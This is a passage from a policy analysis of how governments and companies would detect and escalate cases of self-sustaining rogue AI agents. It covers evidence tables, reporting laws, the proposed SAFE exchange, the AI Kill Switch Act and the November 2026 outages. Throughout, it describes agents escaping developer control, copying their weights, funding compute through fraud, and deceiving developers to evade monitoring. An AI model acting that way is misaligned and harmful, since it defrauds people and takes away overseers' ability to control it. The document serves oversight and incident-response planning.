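Very large losses would come last. The 5,000 frauds in the earlier example cost $10 million in total. If a population stole that much in its first year and the annual rate then doubled every six months, it would take about five more years to match the scam compounds. It might never need to steal that much, because a sum equal to the 2025 losses from business email compromise would pay for a year of computing for roughly 110,000 very active agents, at about $27,000 each.

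Agents that supported themselves by lawful freelance work would most resemble the North Korean IT workers. But those workers became a national-security matter because their wages went to a sanctioned government, which would not be true of the agents.

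## What evidence would trigger escalation, and through which channels

If a population of agents interrupts no service and shows no link to a state, a national agency would probably take the case only if someone brought it good evidence. The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column is a judgment about who would act first, because no agency has published rules for such a case.

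| Evidence | Who could obtain it | What else could explain it | Whom it would probably move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim suspects an AI agent | Any victim | A skilled human attacker with good software | Local police or IC3 |
| An analyst matches the intruder to a model | Security companies and owners of decoys | A criminal who uses the same model | The model's developer, then the FBI |
| Attacks continue after a provider closes the account | The provider and the victims together | An operator with spare accounts | The FBI or the UK's National Crime Agency |
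| Copies run on computing that nobody admits to renting | Cloud companies, or police with a warrant | A thief with a stolen identity | The FBI, and CISA if the machines run critical services |
| Income pays for further copies | Banks, exchanges and payment companies | A criminal who reinvests profits | The US Treasury's financial crime unit and the FBI |
| Unrelated incidents share a lineage | Anyone with copies of the agents from several cases | One criminal group, or a popular tool | The White House's Cyber Response Group or the Super Intelligence Force |

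### How strong each kind of evidence is

A victim can correctly blame an AI agent and still get no one to act. In July, Hugging Face's investigators inferred from the sophistication of an attack that an autonomous agent had probably broken in, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. A skilled human team could have carried out an equally sophisticated attack, but Hugging Face had the intruder's logs to support its view. A packaging supplier that told the police an AI agent had probably targeted it would have only a fake invoice as evidence, and the most it could expect is an AI tag on its complaint.

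If analysts can match an intruder to a model, the model's developer has a reason to search its own logs. Analysts can now use decoys to identify the model in about 90% of staged attacks. To say that an intruder behaves like a particular developer's rogue agents, they also need published details of earlier incidents, and companies publish few. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the incidents (about seven) came with the exact model and version, and 24% came with a full account of the root cause.

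Closing an account is a crude test of whether the agents depend on it. If the attacks stop, they probably did. If the attacks continue, either the agents had a fallback or the provider closed the wrong account. A provider could learn more by closing accounts at random hours. If the agents recovered within minutes every time, even at night, a person was probably not switching accounts by hand, though an operator could have written the switch into the software. The provider knows when it closed each account, but only the victims know whether the attacks continued. If police learned from both that the attacks had continued after the closures, they would have a practical reason to escalate the case, because closing accounts one at a time was not working.

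A cloud company may discover that the person named on an account never rented the servers. This alone looks like fraud, since criminals who mine cryptocurrency also use stolen identities. The contents of the servers would be much better evidence, since investigators might find a model's weights, the agents' instructions and notes that one copy left for the next. National Law Review notes that NIST, NSA and CISA flagged copying weights and running unmonitored inference as particular concerns in the practices they published in October. But a cloud company that sees only a false identity will probably close the account and erase the disks.

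Payment records could show that money from frauds or freelance work went to cloud companies and that new servers started soon afterwards. A human criminal who reinvests profits would leave the same pattern, but the records would let officials estimate growth, which CISA's severity score leaves out. If 100 agents each cost $27,000 a year to run and earned $54,000, after a year they would have covered their costs and saved enough to run another 100 for a year. Officials could use that forecast to argue for action while the losses were still small.

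Showing that agents share a lineage requires stricter evidence than showing that they use the same tool, because thousands of strangers may have downloaded the same program. Scholars infer that two old manuscripts have a common ancestor when both repeat the same copying mistakes. Investigators could similarly look for mistakes, private notes or signing keys that agents passed from copy to copy.

Suppose that an inherited mistake has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in an unrelated installation. Two such mistakes would match by chance about once in a million comparisons. Comparing 1,600 installations with one another takes about 1.28 million comparisons, so analysts should expect about one false match if they require two shared mistakes, and about 0.001 if they require three. The calculation assumes that the mistakes arose independently, so any that came with the original download don't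 count.

If the agents in many small cases were found to share a lineage, the draft US response plan would allow officials to rate those cases together as one large one. A shared lineage would not show that nobody was in charge, since a criminal group can also copy its agents from victim to victim. The best evidence that nobody was in charge is still a developer's or former operator's record of losing control. A developer with such a record could report it directly to a national agency, regardless of what the victims had found.

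### Who has to report what

The law requires some people who hold this evidence to report it. The table covers the main AI reporting laws in the United States and the EU, along with the US rules for critical infrastructure.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
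| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Largely as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Companies in critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA |

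Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escaped model that stole money from thousands of people would not meet that condition. Deception is also a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that caught its agents escaping might have to report the deception even if the agents had hurt nobody.

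The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline also covers a model that copies out its own weights, so the code is the closest fit for a case where a developer loses control of its agents. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but that duty does not apply yet.

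The US rules for critical infrastructure make the victim responsible for reporting an incident. A checklist for companies from Tech Jacks Solutions still describes the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as proposed. If agents took over a hospital's servers, the hospital could have to report the intrusion within three days. Its report would describe the damage to its systems but might not mention AI, because the hospital could easily not know that AI was involved.

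All these deadlines start when someone discovers or suspects an incident. If a developer takes 60 days to notice that its agents have escaped, its report is due by day 63 under a 72-hour deadline and by day 75 under a 15-day deadline. Earlier detection would save far more time than a stricter deadline. In Manifold's 59 incidents, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, but that includes both the time companies took to notice and the time they took to publish.

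### Agents that no reporting duty covers

Suppose that agents run a modified open-weight model on rented servers and take about $2,000 from each of many small companies in different countries. The model's original developer does not know this. The victims do not run critical infrastructure, so they can choose whether to report. The cloud company has the best evidence, but it did not develop the model, and it is not a victim as long as someone pays the bill. None of the four laws would require the developer, the victims or the cloud company to report anything to a government.

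Under SB 53, people who have no duty to report an incident can still do so. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, and lets the office pass them to the federal government. A cloud company's engineer or a private researcher could use this channel, but they would first have to know it exists and believe that the case fits a definition centered on death, injury and catastrophe.

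Banks are a more useful exception, because the law makes them report suspicious customers even when the bank has lost nothing. US banks must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about suspected money laundering of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days. An account that collected the money from three of the $2,000 frauds would pass that threshold. But FinCEN received about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023, and a report about these agents would describe unexplained transfers under a false name. Investigators would have the payment trail on file but would need another reason to look for it.

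### The industry's proposed exchange

NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The largest industry proposal of 2026, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is for information sharing. Participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced in July, published the draft on 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it.

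Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the incidents that members of a coalition of more than 120 organizations would report. These include cases where an AI system breaks into someone else's systems, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorized. Members would also report some near misses. They would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A public factual report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

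The draft would require members to report incidents regardless of intent. This suits agents without an operator, because a cloud company would not need to find out who was in charge before reporting. The draft also invites cloud companies, toolmakers and independent researchers to take part, who are among those most likely to come across such agents. A shared collection of prompts, credentials and agent logs would make it easier to discover that two incidents had a common lineage.

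Other features of SAFE are less suited to rogue populations. Its designers modeled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, and an Nvidia executive compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. A company can hand over the harness logs of its own agents, but a self-sustaining population would keep its logs on machines it controlled. Government agencies could join only as observers, and the Linux Foundation describes SAFE's purpose as learning rather than enforcement. SAFE could help its members recognize a rogue population, but someone would still have to report it to the FBI.

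Limited participation is another weakness. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members of the alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although those four disclosed many of the year's incidents. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that hundreds of other companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. The draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging facts. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but a cloud company that had unknowingly hosted the agents would still have reason not to disclose it.

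### Government channels

In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organizations to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the AI centers at NIST and NSA, after meeting any legal duties. The agencies also tell AI developers to give outsiders a way to contact them. This would help a victim that had matched an intruder to a model, since the model's developer could check its logs the same day.

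The practices do little else for victims. The security company executive who criticized them in TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of those actions had reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time, but the practices are mainly for organizations that do. The executive estimated that the total was probably more than 80, while Manifold listed 59 over a longer period. There is no official register to check these counts against.

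NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a second part might cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm. The second part could give an office a category for fraud by unattended agents, even if the agents never broke into a computer. NIST also plans to examine which logs and provenance records investigators need.

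In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. One government would have to notice a population of rogue agents before the two could discuss it there. The channel would suit a case in which the agents used rented servers in both countries, because ordinary legal requests between the two are slow. Officials might also use it to ask whether the other government was behind an attack, but a denial would be weak evidence, since a government running the agents itself would also deny it.

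The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government the power to act as well as information. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and that the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. According to Eastern Eye, the bill would also make companies report serious AI failures.

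According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could issue an order if unintended AI conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The 5,000 frauds in the earlier example cost $10 million, a tenth of that threshold. But the secretary could also act without such harm if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorized access to its own weights. A system that escaped from its developer would probably meet one of these conditions on the first day.

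The bill's limits on coverage matter more here. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices to develop, and to companies that operate such a system for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The company would carry out the order itself, so it could cut off agents that still called its model through an account, but it could not switch off a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's server. The small models that Anthropic's researchers ran on television boxes would probably fall well below the $100 million threshold.

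Fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve cyber intrusions. He also worried that companies would do only the legal minimum. His doubt about speed is well founded for a self-sustaining population of agents, because officials would have to work out which company's model the agents used before they could issue an order.

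The government has already forced one company to withdraw two models without this law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and it lifted the order eighteen days later, AI Central reports. The order concerned the nationality of users, not rogue agents, but it shows that an agency can act quickly against a model when it knows which company to contact.

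### What the exercises take for granted

Officials have practiced for AI incidents, though mostly for a different kind than rogue agents would cause. In 2024, CISA ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise dealt with incidents that disrupt an AI system's behavior and endanger the system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information on any of them. Under this definition, the AI system is mainly a victim. Rogue agents that defrauded people from rented servers would not clearly fit it, because nothing would have disrupted the agents.

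CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook for cooperation on AI security incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Participants in both exercises looked for better ways to share information, which would be necessary if evidence were scattered among many companies. But they already knew that the subject was an AI incident, while a fraud detective or a cloud company's billing department would have no such hint.

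In *Robot Insurgency*, an exercise by the research institute RAND, participants act as the president's senior security advisers and respond to a destructive cyberattack in which it is unclear who is responsible. The right response depends on who the attacker is. Sanctions or retaliation make sense against a foreign government but have no effect on AI agents that nobody controls, and retaliating against the wrong government could start a conflict.

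The scenario starts when the attack is large enough for everyone to notice and the case has already reached the White House. For a quiet population, those would be the hardest steps. An exercise that began with 125 small frauds, an unpaid cloud bill and a bank's report to FinCEN, each handled by a different office, would test whether anyone connected them. NIST's road map mentions tabletop exercises as a way to find gaps in AI incident response, so work under the road map would be a reasonable place to try one.

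### The November outages as a false alarm

The outages of November 2026 tested how officials react when AI is publicly suspected. The outages halted flights nationwide and affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and a classified internal network at the NSA. Mullin, the homeland security secretary, passed on a contact's theory about superintelligence without evidence, while other officials denied that a cyberattack was under way.

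One of them was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the Super Intelligence Force. He blamed organizations that were patching and upgrading old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. But four days after the flights stopped, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear. By then, the explanations for that failure had included a copper wire, a vendor, an overloaded network and a router.

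T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the newspaper that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency such as AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. A simple calculation supports Lin's caution. Suppose failures large enough to make national news happen independently, at an average rate of two a week. The chance of six or more in a particular week is 1.7%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is 58%. If the average were one a week, the yearly chance would fall to about 3%, and a common cause would deserve more attention.

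Rob Karas, an official in the CISA branch that looks for weaknesses in organizations' networks, said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's outages with those of the 52 weeks before and found them up slightly, but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). This is good evidence against a broad wave of attacks, but weaker evidence about the famous failures, because a count gives a brief local fault the same weight as a nationwide halt to flights. If a normal week had 2,000 outages, six enormous ones would raise the total by 0.3%.

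AI could also have contributed without any agent misbehaving. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools now find weaknesses so quickly that companies and agencies have to install many patches at once, which puts a heavy strain on their systems. If he is right, someone who blamed AI for an outage could be partly correct even if no rogue agent was involved.

Such episodes could make a real case easier to recognize. CISA now has a baseline for comparison and a team that has used it. Representative Mike Lawler called for an immediate briefing to Congress, so an agency with evidence of unattended agents would have found someone there willing to listen that week. Marcus Rogers, a forensics specialist at Purdue University, criticized companies for ruling out a cyberattack too early. If they take his criticism seriously, they may wait longer before ruling one out and preserve more evidence.

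On the other hand, false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from experience, shows how fast this could happen. Someone who starts with no idea whether such alarms are true, and then sees n false ones in a row, should give the next a 1/(n + 2) chance of being true. The chance falls from 50% at the start to 25% after two false alarms and 20% after three. An office that escalated only above 25%, as in the earlier example, would stop escalating after the second false alarm. Officials who had publicly denied a cyberattack would also find it embarrassing to reverse themselves, and Clayton is one of the people who would have to be convinced.

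The false alarms over the November outages have probably made it harder to recognize agents that reveal themselves only through unexplained failures. Officials would have good reason to doubt a report based on another outage and speculation on television, because it would resemble the November episode. The false alarms should hardly count against a disk image that contained a model, its instructions and the payment records for its servers, which would be a very different kind of evidence. They should also make little difference to a case that a cloud company brings with its own logs, provided that the official who receives it doesn't dismiss it on seeing the word "AI".
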